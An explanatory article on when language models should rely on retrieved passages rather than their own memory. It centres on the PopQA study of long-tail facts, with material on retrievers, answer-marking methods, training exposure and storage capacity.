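# When language models should trust retrieved text over their own memory, especially for rare facts

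## Two sources for an answer: the model's weights and a retrieved passage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions, and as a by-product stores a good deal of factual information in them. The model can therefore often answer factual questions correctly without consulting outside text. Researchers call the knowledge stored in the weights parametric memory, and answering from it alone closed-book answering. Developers can also attach a search system, which fetches text from an outside collection such as Wikipedia and places it in the prompt beside the question. This text is the retrieved passage, which some papers call non-parametric memory.

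A model's memory and a retrieved passage fail on different questions. Memory is patchy on subjects that few people write about, while search sometimes returns the wrong page. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2022) studied when to use each. Using PopQA, their dataset of about 14,000 questions, they found that retrieval helps most on little-known subjects and can make answers worse on famous ones.

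### One question, two routes

Lazar Ristovski directed the 1999 Serbian-language film *The White Suit*. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, the PopQA question "Who was the director of The White Suit?" On the closed-book route, the prompt contained the question and a cue for the answer, and the model generated a likely continuation token by token. It wrongly named Sachin Kundalkar. This procedure doesn't look up a record or check that one exists, so the model produces a plausible name whether or not its weights hold the fact.

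In the other route, a search system first compares the question with passages from a copy of Wikipedia (here from December 2018) and adds the best match to the prompt before the model runs. For this question, the best match was part of a biography of Ristovski that mentions the film and lists directing among his roles in it. The same model, with the same weights, then generated "Lazar Ristovski". The model still relies on those weights to read the passage, and they still make some names more likely than others, whatever the passage contains.

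The question is based on a triple, a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (*The White Suit*, director, Lazar Ristovski). PopQA takes its triples from Wikidata, a public database of such facts, and has a question template for each of 16 relation types, including director, author, country and colour. If Wikidata lists several objects for the same subject and relation, any of them counts as correct. The relation type matters because some kinds of fact are easy to guess. A model that answers "red" to every question about colour will sometimes be right even when it has no information about the subject.

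A question's subject matters because a few subjects get an enormous amount of attention, while a very large number, known as the long tail, get hardly any. There is no agreed point where the tail begins. Mallen and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views and, for some comparisons, took the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA as the tail. An older dataset, EntityQuestions, ranks subjects by the number of Wikipedia links that point to them. Both measures are stand-ins for exposure, the number of times a subject or fact appears in a model's training data. Exposure is presumably what affects the model's recall, but counting mentions across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's training text.

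### Finding the passage

Search systems of this kind come in two main types. Keyword retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. In BM25, the standard formula, words that occur in few documents count for more, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and a length correction keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words. BM25 needs no training, but it relies on near-exact matches, so a passage that calls somebody a "film-maker" gains nothing from the word "director" in the question.

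Dense retrieval tries to compare meanings. A neural network *f* turns the question *q* and each document *d* into vectors (lists of numbers), and the relevance score is their dot product, *s*(*q*, *d*) = ⟨*f*(*q*), *f*(*d*)⟩, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) introduced Contriever, the dense retriever used in the PopQA experiments, in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*. They trained the network without human labels by cutting two random excerpts from one document and teaching it to score that pair above pairs from different documents. Contriever beat BM25 on 11 of the 15 datasets in BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests, as measured by how many relevant documents appeared among the first hundred results.

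Retrieval can help a model with rare facts, but a dense retriever such as Contriever can itself struggle with rare names. PopQA asks in what city Zijah Sokolović was born, and davinci-003 correctly answered Sarajevo without help. Contriever retrieved a biography of Ali Sokol, a Yugoslav lung specialist from Orahovac, and with that in the prompt the model answered Orahovac. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues had already found that an earlier dense retriever, DPR, represents common entities well but struggles to tell rarer ones apart. On their dataset, EntityQuestions, *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports that the first 20 passages contained an answer for 70.8% of questions with BM25 and 56.6% with DPR. The usual explanation, repeated in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024), is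 that infrequent names appear too seldom in the dense retriever's training data, while BM25 doesn't depend on such data.

The hit rate, which papers usually call recall@1, measures search quality as the share of questions whose top passage contains a correct answer. A passage counts as a hit if the words of the answer occur anywhere in it. One PopQA question is who produced *The Faculty*, and the expected answer is Robert Rodriguez. The top passage Contriever retrieves names Rodriguez as the film's director and gives no producer. It counts as a hit, though a careful reader could not answer the question from it.

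### Marking the answers

Programs also mark the models' answers by comparing strings. The older convention, exact match, accepts an answer only if all of it matches an entry in the answer key, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. A correct answer given in a full sentence is therefore usually marked wrong. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With no examples in its prompt, davinci-003 scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. About half of all the mismatches they studied were answers that expressed the same meaning in different words. Others occurred because the key's list of answers was incomplete, or because the model gave a date or place at a different level of detail from the key.

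Strict string matching is likely to underrate memory relative to retrieval. A system that copies its answer from a passage tends to reproduce the answer key's wording, while a model answering from memory has no passage to copy from. In the same study, exact match put a system built on DPR 12 points ahead of closed-book davinci-003 with examples in its prompt (45.9% against 33.9%), but human judges put it 17 points behind (58.8% against 75.8%).

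Mallen and colleagues used a more lenient rule that counts an answer as correct if any part of it matches an entry in the key. This handles answers written as full sentences, but it still marks a correct name wrong if the key lacks it, and it accepts an answer that names several candidates if one of them matches. The question about *The Faculty* shows both problems. Without the passage, davinci-003 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez and was marked correct. With the passage, it named only Avellan and was marked wrong. The paper lists this as a case where retrieval did damage. Retrieval may have hurt the answer, but the failure may also be partly due to a gap in the key.

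### From stored facts to retrieval on demand

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first standard test of weights as a store of facts. The test turned subject-relation-object triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model ranked the right word first. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, ranked it first for 32.3% of facts across 41 Wikidata relations. A conventional program that extracted facts from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT-large reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

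These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the test admitted only single-token answers, which excludes almost all film directors' full names, and a baseline that always ranked a relation's most common objects first scored 22.0%. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, collects later findings that BERT's accuracy drops steeply when a prompt includes a negation or an irrelevant statement, and that the model can guess from surface cues, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of a stored fact than it seems.

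In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences and named the task closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. They trained T5, a Google model, on questions and answers without any supporting documents. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rose from 23.8% at 220 million parameters to 42.3% at 11 billion. Further training on restoring deleted names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 51.0%, compared with 57.9% for a system that searched with DPR. They also checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that automatic scoring had marked wrong, and judged only 62% to be real errors. They acknowledged that the model produces realistic-looking answers when it is uncertain and that nobody can directly update a fact in its weights, two drawbacks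 that still motivate retrieval.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined the two sources in one system and described them as parametric and non-parametric memory. DPR searches 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and a generator with 400 million parameters reads the best few. For a question *x*, the probability of an answer *y* is roughly

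*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over the top passages *z*. Each passage in effect votes for an answer, with a weight that depends on how relevant the retriever rates it. The system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, where the 11-billion-parameter T5 had reached 36.6% closed-book. Mallen and colleagues later used a much simpler arrangement, with one passage, pasted into the prompt of a model that had no special training for it.

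Two side experiments in the 2020 paper help show where the system's answers come from. The first swapped the system's copy of Wikipedia and asked who held each of 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 12% of them with the 2018 copy, so replacing the text changed its answers without retraining. In the second experiment, on Natural Questions, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of its retrieved passages contained the answer. Clues in the passages may account for some of these correct answers, but the model's memory must also have contributed, so not all of the system's accuracy with retrieval switched on comes from retrieval.

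By then a related line of work was asking whether every lookup was worth making. A nearest-neighbour language model searches a store of earlier contexts at each token and mixes what followed them into its own prediction:

*p* = λ · *p*(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · *p*(model).

He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) found in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that this mixing made 61% of the correct next tokens less likely, even though it improved prediction overall. They trained a small network to set λ from the preceding text, using features such as how common the last few words were, and skipped the lookups with the smallest λ. Skipping half of the lookups caused almost no loss in prediction quality and made the system nearly twice as fast. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) set λ by how closely the best retrieved item resembled the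 current context, which improved prediction by nearly 4%. Their rule saves no lookups because it needs the search results to set λ, but it can give less weight to a poor match, which is impossible for a rule that sets λ before searching.

He and colleagues used the name adaptive retrieval for their method, which decides at each token whether to search. Mallen and colleagues, who cite both papers, decide once per question instead. Their rule, also named Adaptive Retrieval, searches only when the popularity of the question's subject falls below a threshold. A retrieval gate is any rule that decides question by question whether to search. The division into two sources persists in *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), which trains an add-on memory to absorb what retrieval would have supplied. The paper reports as an advantage that the add-on turns 21% fewer of the model's correct answers into wrong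 ones than a memory trained to imitate nearest-neighbour search.

### Benefit, reliance and warrant

Discussions of this research often conflate three questions that need different experiments. The first is about benefit, or whether adding a passage raises accuracy. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions with and without passages and comparing the scores. The second is about reliance, or whether the model's answer follows the passage or its memory. This can be tested only in a knowledge conflict, where the two support different answers. The third is about warrant, or whether the model should follow the passage, given what can be known about the passage and the model's memory before the correct answer is revealed.

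In PopQA, models sometimes follow a retrieved passage without good reason, which can make their answers worse or better. Asked who directed *Black*, davinci-003 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali. When Contriever retrieved a biography of Noel Black, an American director, the model changed its answer to "Noel Black", although the biography was about a man with that surname, not a film with that title. Another question, "In what country is Pierre?", refers to the city in South Dakota. The model said France without retrieval, but correctly said the United States when given a passage about an American basketball player called Pierre. The passage gave it no good reason to change its answer, yet a table of accuracies would not distinguish this case from *The White Suit*.

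In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) altered passages so that the text supported a false answer. For instance, they replaced Ukraine with Brazil in a paragraph about a country that borders Belarus and Romania, and a model that answered "Brazil" scored a point. This is a sensible way to test whether an answer comes from the text, which they needed to know because they were training a model to give two answers, one from each source. But here too, a high score shows that the model follows passages, including false ones, and is no evidence that following them is wise.

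The 2022 paper measured the benefit of retrieval. It did not test which source a model follows, although summaries sometimes present it that way. If davinci-003 gives the right director both with and without a passage, the comparison cannot show which source produced the answer given with the passage. In cases such as *Black*, the answer does change when a passage is added, but the authors chose those cases to explain losses in accuracy. An estimate of reliance would need all the conflicts, including those in which the model kept to its memory and those in which both sources were wrong. The paper's title mentions trust, which can suggest that the paper also covers when a source deserves to be believed. Adaptive Retrieval does offer practical advice, but only about whether to fetch a passage. Its popularity threshold does not settle what a model should do with a doubtful passage already in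 its prompt.

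## How accuracy from memory falls with popularity: the PopQA study

A popularity threshold is useful only if popularity predicts which questions a model can answer unaided. Mallen and colleagues tested this on ten models before adding any retrieval. They needed questions about both famous and obscure subjects, sorted by relation type (the kind of fact each question asks for). Natural Questions, the usual test set, was unsuitable because well-known subjects dominate it and its questions, which people typed into Google, are phrased in so many ways that they are difficult to sort.

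### Building PopQA

The researchers wrote PopQA's question templates by hand, for example "What is [subject] the capital of?", and found that other wordings gave much the same results. Every question keeps its links to Wikidata, so nobody has to infer the subject or the relation type from the text. The *Dataset Card for PopQA* on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists monthly Wikipedia page views for both the subject and the answer.

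A purely random draw from Wikidata would have yielded too few famous subjects to study, so the researchers favoured subjects that web text mentions often. For each candidate triple they drew a random number *R*, uniformly between 0 and 1, and kept the triple only if

*f* > exp(8*R* − 6),

where *f* is the frequency of the subject's names, as exact strings, in an 800 MB random sample of C4, a large collection of web pages. Rearranging the inequality gives a triple's chance of passing as (ln *f* + 6)/8, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Each tenfold increase in *f* therefore adds about 29 percentage points. The paper's appendix gives no unit for *f*. If it is a plain count, a subject with one mention in the sample had a 75% chance, and a subject with eight or more was certain to pass. A subject with no mentions could never pass, so PopQA leaves out the most obscure subjects in Wikidata.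 The researchers also stopped adding triples for a relation type once it had 2,000.

This rule counts strings regardless of what they refer to. A film called *Black* presumably scores highly because the word is common, even if few people have heard of the film. This may be one reason PopQA contains questions with ambiguous subjects. *Co-LMLM* (2026) gives the example "Who is the author of Rage?", which is ambiguous because at least five books have that title. A model that correctly names the author of a different *Rage* gets no credit, and the dataset's page views are for only one of the books.

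EntityQuestions, the dataset from *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, provides a second test. It covers 24 relation types with up to 1,000 randomly chosen facts for each, and its questions resemble PopQA's ("Where was Arve Furset born?"). Most of its subjects are little known, so it is more useful for testing the long tail than famous subjects. Because it doesn't record which Wikidata entry a name refers to, Mallen and colleagues used only the 82% of questions whose subject matched exactly one entry.

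### Ten models without retrieval

The ten models came from three families. Meta's OPT models had 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo models, from the open research group EleutherAI, had 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion. The other two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003. On PopQA, the OPT and GPT-Neo prompts began with 15 worked examples, one from each of the other relation types. The prompt for a question about a director therefore showed how to answer but included no other question about directors.

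The study gave the GPT-3 models no examples in their prompts, because including them throughout would have cost more than $3,000. Their scores are therefore not fully comparable with those of the other model families. davinci-003 often answered in full sentences, which the study's lenient marking rule accepts, so the lack of examples probably lowered its score less than it would have under exact match.

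GPT-3 answered about 35% of PopQA questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25% correctly. To measure the effect of popularity, the researchers correlated the logarithm of the subject's page views with whether the model answered correctly, scored as 1 or 0. Taking the logarithm makes a rise from 100 to 1,000 views count as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The correlation was positive for almost every relation type. It was roughly 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for davinci-003.

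A correlation of 0.4 is substantial for a yes-or-no outcome. At 35% accuracy, it means the subjects of correctly answered questions average about 0.8 standard deviations higher in log popularity than the subjects of the others. Popularity still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so it is a weak guide to whether any single answer is right. The correlation is lower for the smallest model because small models get far fewer questions about famous subjects right than large ones do, but do about as badly on obscure subjects, so popularity makes less difference to their scores.

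On the 4,000 least popular questions, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 15% correctly, the 20-billion one 16% and davinci-003 19%, according to the paper's results section. The introduction gives 16% for the 6-billion model, but the difference is within the sampling error of about one point either way. Davinci-003 led the 20-billion model by only 3 points on these questions, compared with 10 points on the whole dataset. These figures imply accuracies of roughly 41% for davinci-003 and 29% for the 20-billion model on the remaining 10,000 or so questions. Most of the gain from size came on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

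Later models show the same pattern. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Meta's LLaMA-3-8B correctly recalled only 52% of facts about subjects in the highest of three page-view groups, and 5% in the lowest.

PopQA also remains hard for small open models. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on all 14,267 questions. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 18% for Qwen3-4B to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts and marking differed from the 2022 study, so these scores don't show whether any of the six is better than davinci-003. Size predicted the ranking poorly, with Qwen3-14B scoring 19% and Qwen3-8B 21%.

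Fan and colleagues then trained each model on a separate pool of questions, rewarding correct final answers and statements whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. Accuracy on PopQA rose by 4 to 13 points, and all six models improved most on the most popular quarter of the questions. The models saw no retrieved text during this training, so much of the improvement probably came from facts already in their weights. If so, ordinary closed-book scores understate what a model has stored, particularly about famous subjects.

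Much stronger models can also recall less about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested how many known facts about a subject a model could produce, with 200 subjects in each of three popularity groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the facts for the least popular group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct hardly changed (76%, 75% and 79%), so its main problem with obscure subjects was leaving facts out. Meta's Llama 4 Scout produced only 6% to 8% of the facts in every group. Its results varied little with popularity because, like the smallest GPT-Neo model, it covered even popular subjects poorly.

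### Facts that a model can guess

Accuracy depends on the type of relation as well as on popularity. For PopQA questions about who directed a film, accuracy rises steadily with the film's popularity, and larger models do better. For questions about what country something is in, accuracy is high at every level of popularity, with no trend for any model.

This is probably because a model can often work out the country without having stored the fact. A place name usually gives some clue to the local language, and there are only about 200 countries. A film's title gives few clues to its director, and there are many thousands of directors. Accuracy on questions about sport, like those about country, is fairly high and only weakly linked to popularity. Questions about author and occupation are closer to those about director, with low accuracy that is strongly linked to popularity in larger models.

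Some of the correct answers on the 4,000 least popular questions are therefore likely to be guesses, and the 15% to 19% scores overstate how much the model has memorized about those subjects. Guessing also flattens the curve by adding correct answers at the unpopular end, where the model remembers least, so the overall correlation between popularity and accuracy is probably lower than it would be for memory alone.

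Wrong answers give some idea of how models guess. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of languages in which it had a Wikipedia page. Depending on the dataset, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were better known than the correct ones.

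The model's wrong answers favored famous names most clearly for birthplaces. The median wrong city had 186 pages, against 75 for the median correct city, and the model named only 13 different cities for every 100 wrong answers. Wrong directors were much more varied, with 79 different names for every 100 wrong answers, and the median wrong director was less well known than the median correct one, with 5 pages against 21.

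The trend can even reverse when models can guess the answer from the subject's name. In EntityQuestions, many of the obscure subjects in questions about capitals have names that contain the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Models therefore do well on the least popular and the most popular subjects, and worst on those in between. A straight-line correlation cannot describe this U shape, and its sign depends on which half of the curve supplies most of the questions. The correlation was negative on EntityQuestions but fairly strongly positive on PopQA. The negative result does not show that models remember obscure capitals better than famous ones.

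*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) tested a model on facts from a large database of triples and found no strong correlation between the model's accuracy and page views. Mixing relation types may also help explain this conflicting result. If accuracy rises steeply with popularity for directors but stays flat for countries, a pooled figure can obscure the rise. It is unclear whether this happened here, but the possibility is a good reason to report relation types separately, as Mallen and colleagues did.

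### How well page views track exposure

Mallen and colleagues reported that page views matched their intuitions, but they did not compare the page views with counts from training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) made that comparison in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* for OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data.

They drew 5,000 random Wikidata entries for each of five types of subject and measured each entry's exposure by counting how often its names occur in 7.4 trillion tokens. They kept only the 200 entries of each type with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest. They then compared the ranking by exposure with the ranking by page views between July 2015 and December 2024. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

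| Type of subject | Both groups together | 200 lowest-exposure | 200 highest-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Places | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Organisations | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Creative works | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Products | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The average of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks, because the sample leaves out the 4,600 entries of each type that lie between the extremes. Suppose page views could tell every low-exposure subject from every high-exposure one, but put the subjects within each group in random order. With two groups of equal size, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. More generally, if page views separate the groups perfectly, the correlation is

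ρ = 0.75 + 0.25*r*,

where *r* is the average of the correlations within the two groups. For people, *r* is 0.28 and the formula gives 0.82, which matches the table. The study therefore gives good evidence that page views separate very rare subjects from very common ones, but hardly any about how well they rank the large majority in between.

The 0.10 correlation for the rarest subjects also needs care. They all come from the bottom 4% of their type, and correlations tend to shrink within such a narrow range, where a few miscounted names can change the order. They are probably also more obscure than most of PopQA's tail, since PopQA excluded any subject missing from the C4 sample. The figure is a reason for caution about PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, but it doesn't measure the error in them.

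*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) provides better evidence about ordinary subjects because it did not select only the extremes. It compared page views with the number of mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a modest rank correlation of 0.35, although a sample of Wikipedia is only a stand-in for a model's whole training text.

Counting entries in Wikidata is not obviously a better way to estimate how often a subject appears in training data. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), such counts had a rank correlation of 0.26 with frequency in Dolma, an open training dataset. *Beyond Questions* ranked its subjects by the number of Wikidata statements about them, so its popularity groups may only roughly reflect how often those subjects appeared in GPT-5.4's training data.

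Mallen and colleagues (2022) observed directly that accuracy rises with page views, and this main result still holds whatever page views stand for. Noise in a measure usually weakens its correlations, so accuracy is probably linked more strongly to actual exposure than to page views. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *LMEnt*. They trained models on Wikipedia text labelled with the subjects each passage mentions, and found that accuracy on PopQA tracked the number of passages naming both subject and answer better than it tracked page views.

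The OLMo study does cast doubt on small differences in page views. A model may well have read more about a subject with 50 views a month than about one with 200. The problem seems worst for creative works, where page views were a poor guide to how much the model had read even among the 200 most frequent entries. Six of PopQA's relation types (director, producer, screenwriter, composer, author and genre) are mainly about such works.

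Page views also measure the popularity of a whole subject rather than of the fact being asked about. A film has the same page views whether the question is about its director or its composer, though far more people write about the director. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) addresses this with a dataset that also includes counts of how often Wikipedia mentions each subject and relation together.

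### From templates to real questions

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Both datasets consist of questions generated from templates, and the researchers had not firmly established how far the results apply to facts that come up naturally. People often ask questions that involve several facts or give more context than a bare title. Page views change over time and may not reflect how often people discuss a subject on the web, so the researchers invited others to find a better measure of popularity. They also left open whether the findings extend to other kinds of knowledge, such as common sense.

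The PopQA study also raises an ethical concern. Models are likely to have less reliable knowledge of minority groups, and earlier research found that models often rely on stereotypes when uncertain. For example, one PopQA template asks for a person's religion, and a model with no information about that person can still guess from the name.

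## Why rare facts fail: exposure, storage and recall

A model may name the wrong director for an obscure film because its training text gave the right name only once or twice, because its weights didn't keep the name, or because the weights hold the name but the model fails to recall it when asked. PopQA marks all three cases as wrong without distinguishing them, but they call for different remedies. A model can sometimes recover a fact its weights hold by working on the question for longer, but only outside text can supply a fact they lack.

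### Exposure

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured exposure directly by listing the training documents that mention each entity. The paper mainly studied two model families whose training text is public, GPT-Neo and the multilingual BLOOM, which has up to 176 billion parameters. To build the lists, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a document and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

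The researchers then linked the questions and answers in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" yields the pair Dante and Florence, and any training document that mentions both counts as relevant, even if it doesn't say where Dante was born. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some related information. The researchers dropped questions with no relevant documents because the linker had probably made a mistake, so the study covers rare facts but not facts missing from the training data.

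Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, or roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase. Questions about rarely documented facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also compared one human annotator's answers to Natural Questions with those of four others. All five could see the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst.

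To test whether exposure causes the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another from scratch on a reduced copy. They made the copy by picking 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleting every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two models scored about the same on questions with few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly.

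This is good evidence that models learn well-documented facts from those documents. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, where accuracy was already too low to fall much. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers responded by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could also have lowered accuracy on those questions. A comparison with questions whose documents were still in place would have shown how much of the drop came from shorter training.

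They also found that, across all questions, accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention the question's subject alone. But among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, that number no longer correlates with accuracy. A subject's popularity therefore doesn't help a model with a detail that few documents contain. When the subject is famous, a rule based on popularity, such as Adaptive Retrieval, would tend to skip the search for such details.

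*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) similarly found that models recall some facts about prominent subjects better than others. For subjects covered in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years, though the size of this gap is uncertain because the group had only 39 questions. For subjects in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns and other places. Li's explanation is that bibliographies constantly repeat journal names alongside publication years, while a town's founding date usually appears in one section of its Wikipedia page.

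Kandpal and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo models a gold passage, the 300 words around the answer on the correct Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and the models now did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as people had. Questions about rare facts are therefore fairly easy once the right text is in the prompt.

When given the top three paragraphs from BM25 instead, the models still beat their closed-book scores no matter how many training documents covered the fact, and the gains were again largest on rare facts. BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the answer for these rare facts. These results are averages, so retrieval could still have made some individual answers worse.

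### Storage

Researchers measure the storage capacity of a model's weights in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, and picking one of 65,000 film directors would take 16.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work, which follows from the employer. From the number of possible values for each, one person's details take

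log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits.

The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights must hold. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the GPT-2 design they used as their standard stored about 1 bit per parameter.

They then added "junk" text to imitate web pages with little worth learning. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token before the useful text, as a web page might include its site's address, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. The following table applies these rates to a model with 7 billion parameters, ignoring the capacity needed to store people's names.

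| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 300 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 150 million |
| 100 exposures, junk added, useful text marked | 0.5 | 75 million |
| 100 exposures, junk added, nothing marked | 0.05 | 7.5 million |

The top row corresponds to 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. That prediction assumes ideal training, but it suggests that lack of space is not the main reason a model of this size fails on obscure films. The bottom row is closer to real training. A rare fact may appear far fewer than 100 times, among a much larger quantity of other text, so its chances of being stored are probably even worse than that row implies.

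Other methods give different constants. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models by training them on random data, where general patterns are no help. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with random labels and reports about 0.8. Later work often quotes a range of 2 to 4 bits, which is best treated as a rough guide because the constant depends on the set-up.

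### Whether larger models help

The two studies from 2022 seem to reach different conclusions about how much larger models improve recall of rare facts. Mallen and colleagues saw little benefit, since the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model beat the 6-billion one by only a point on PopQA's least popular questions. Kandpal and colleagues described scaling as highly beneficial. On the questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of its size (*R*² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

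The paper's own trend line reaches the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task, only at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, while its introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵) as the size needed for competitive accuracy on such questions. A thousandfold discrepancy can easily arise because model size is on a logarithmic scale, so a modest change in the target accuracy or the slope multiplies the required size many times over. The BLOOM models also span only about two and a half factors of ten, and the line has to extend almost seven more to reach 10¹⁸. Neither number is much use as a forecast, but both show that making models larger was a very inefficient way to learn rare facts.

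Part of the disagreement is about where the tail begins. Natural Questions consists of real searches, so even its rare facts are ones people wanted to know, whereas PopQA's tail comes from database entries that may interest almost nobody. The comparisons also cover different ranges of model size, since going from 6 to 20 billion parameters is only about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

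Li's 2026 benchmark sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity, so that different depths of the tail can be studied separately. The questions cover topics such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Six "landmark" models of increasing strength define the tiers. A question goes into tier two if the second landmark answers it and the first does not, and into tier seven if none of them answers it. Li tested 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Average accuracy across the tiers rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size (*R*² = 0.91).

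The average conceals large differences. A tenfold increase added 7 points in the first tier, 30 in the fourth, 22 in the fifth, 8 in the sixth and only 2 in the seventh. Li models accuracy in tier *i* for a model with *N* parameters as an S-shaped curve,

*A*ᵢ(*N*) = *L*ᵢ / (1 + exp(−*k*ᵢ(log *N* − *m*ᵢ))),

where *L*ᵢ is the ceiling, *k*ᵢ the steepness and *m*ᵢ the value of log *N* at which accuracy reaches half the ceiling. Easy tiers are already near the top of their curves, while the hardest are still near the bottom. Using larger models produces big gains only for facts in between.

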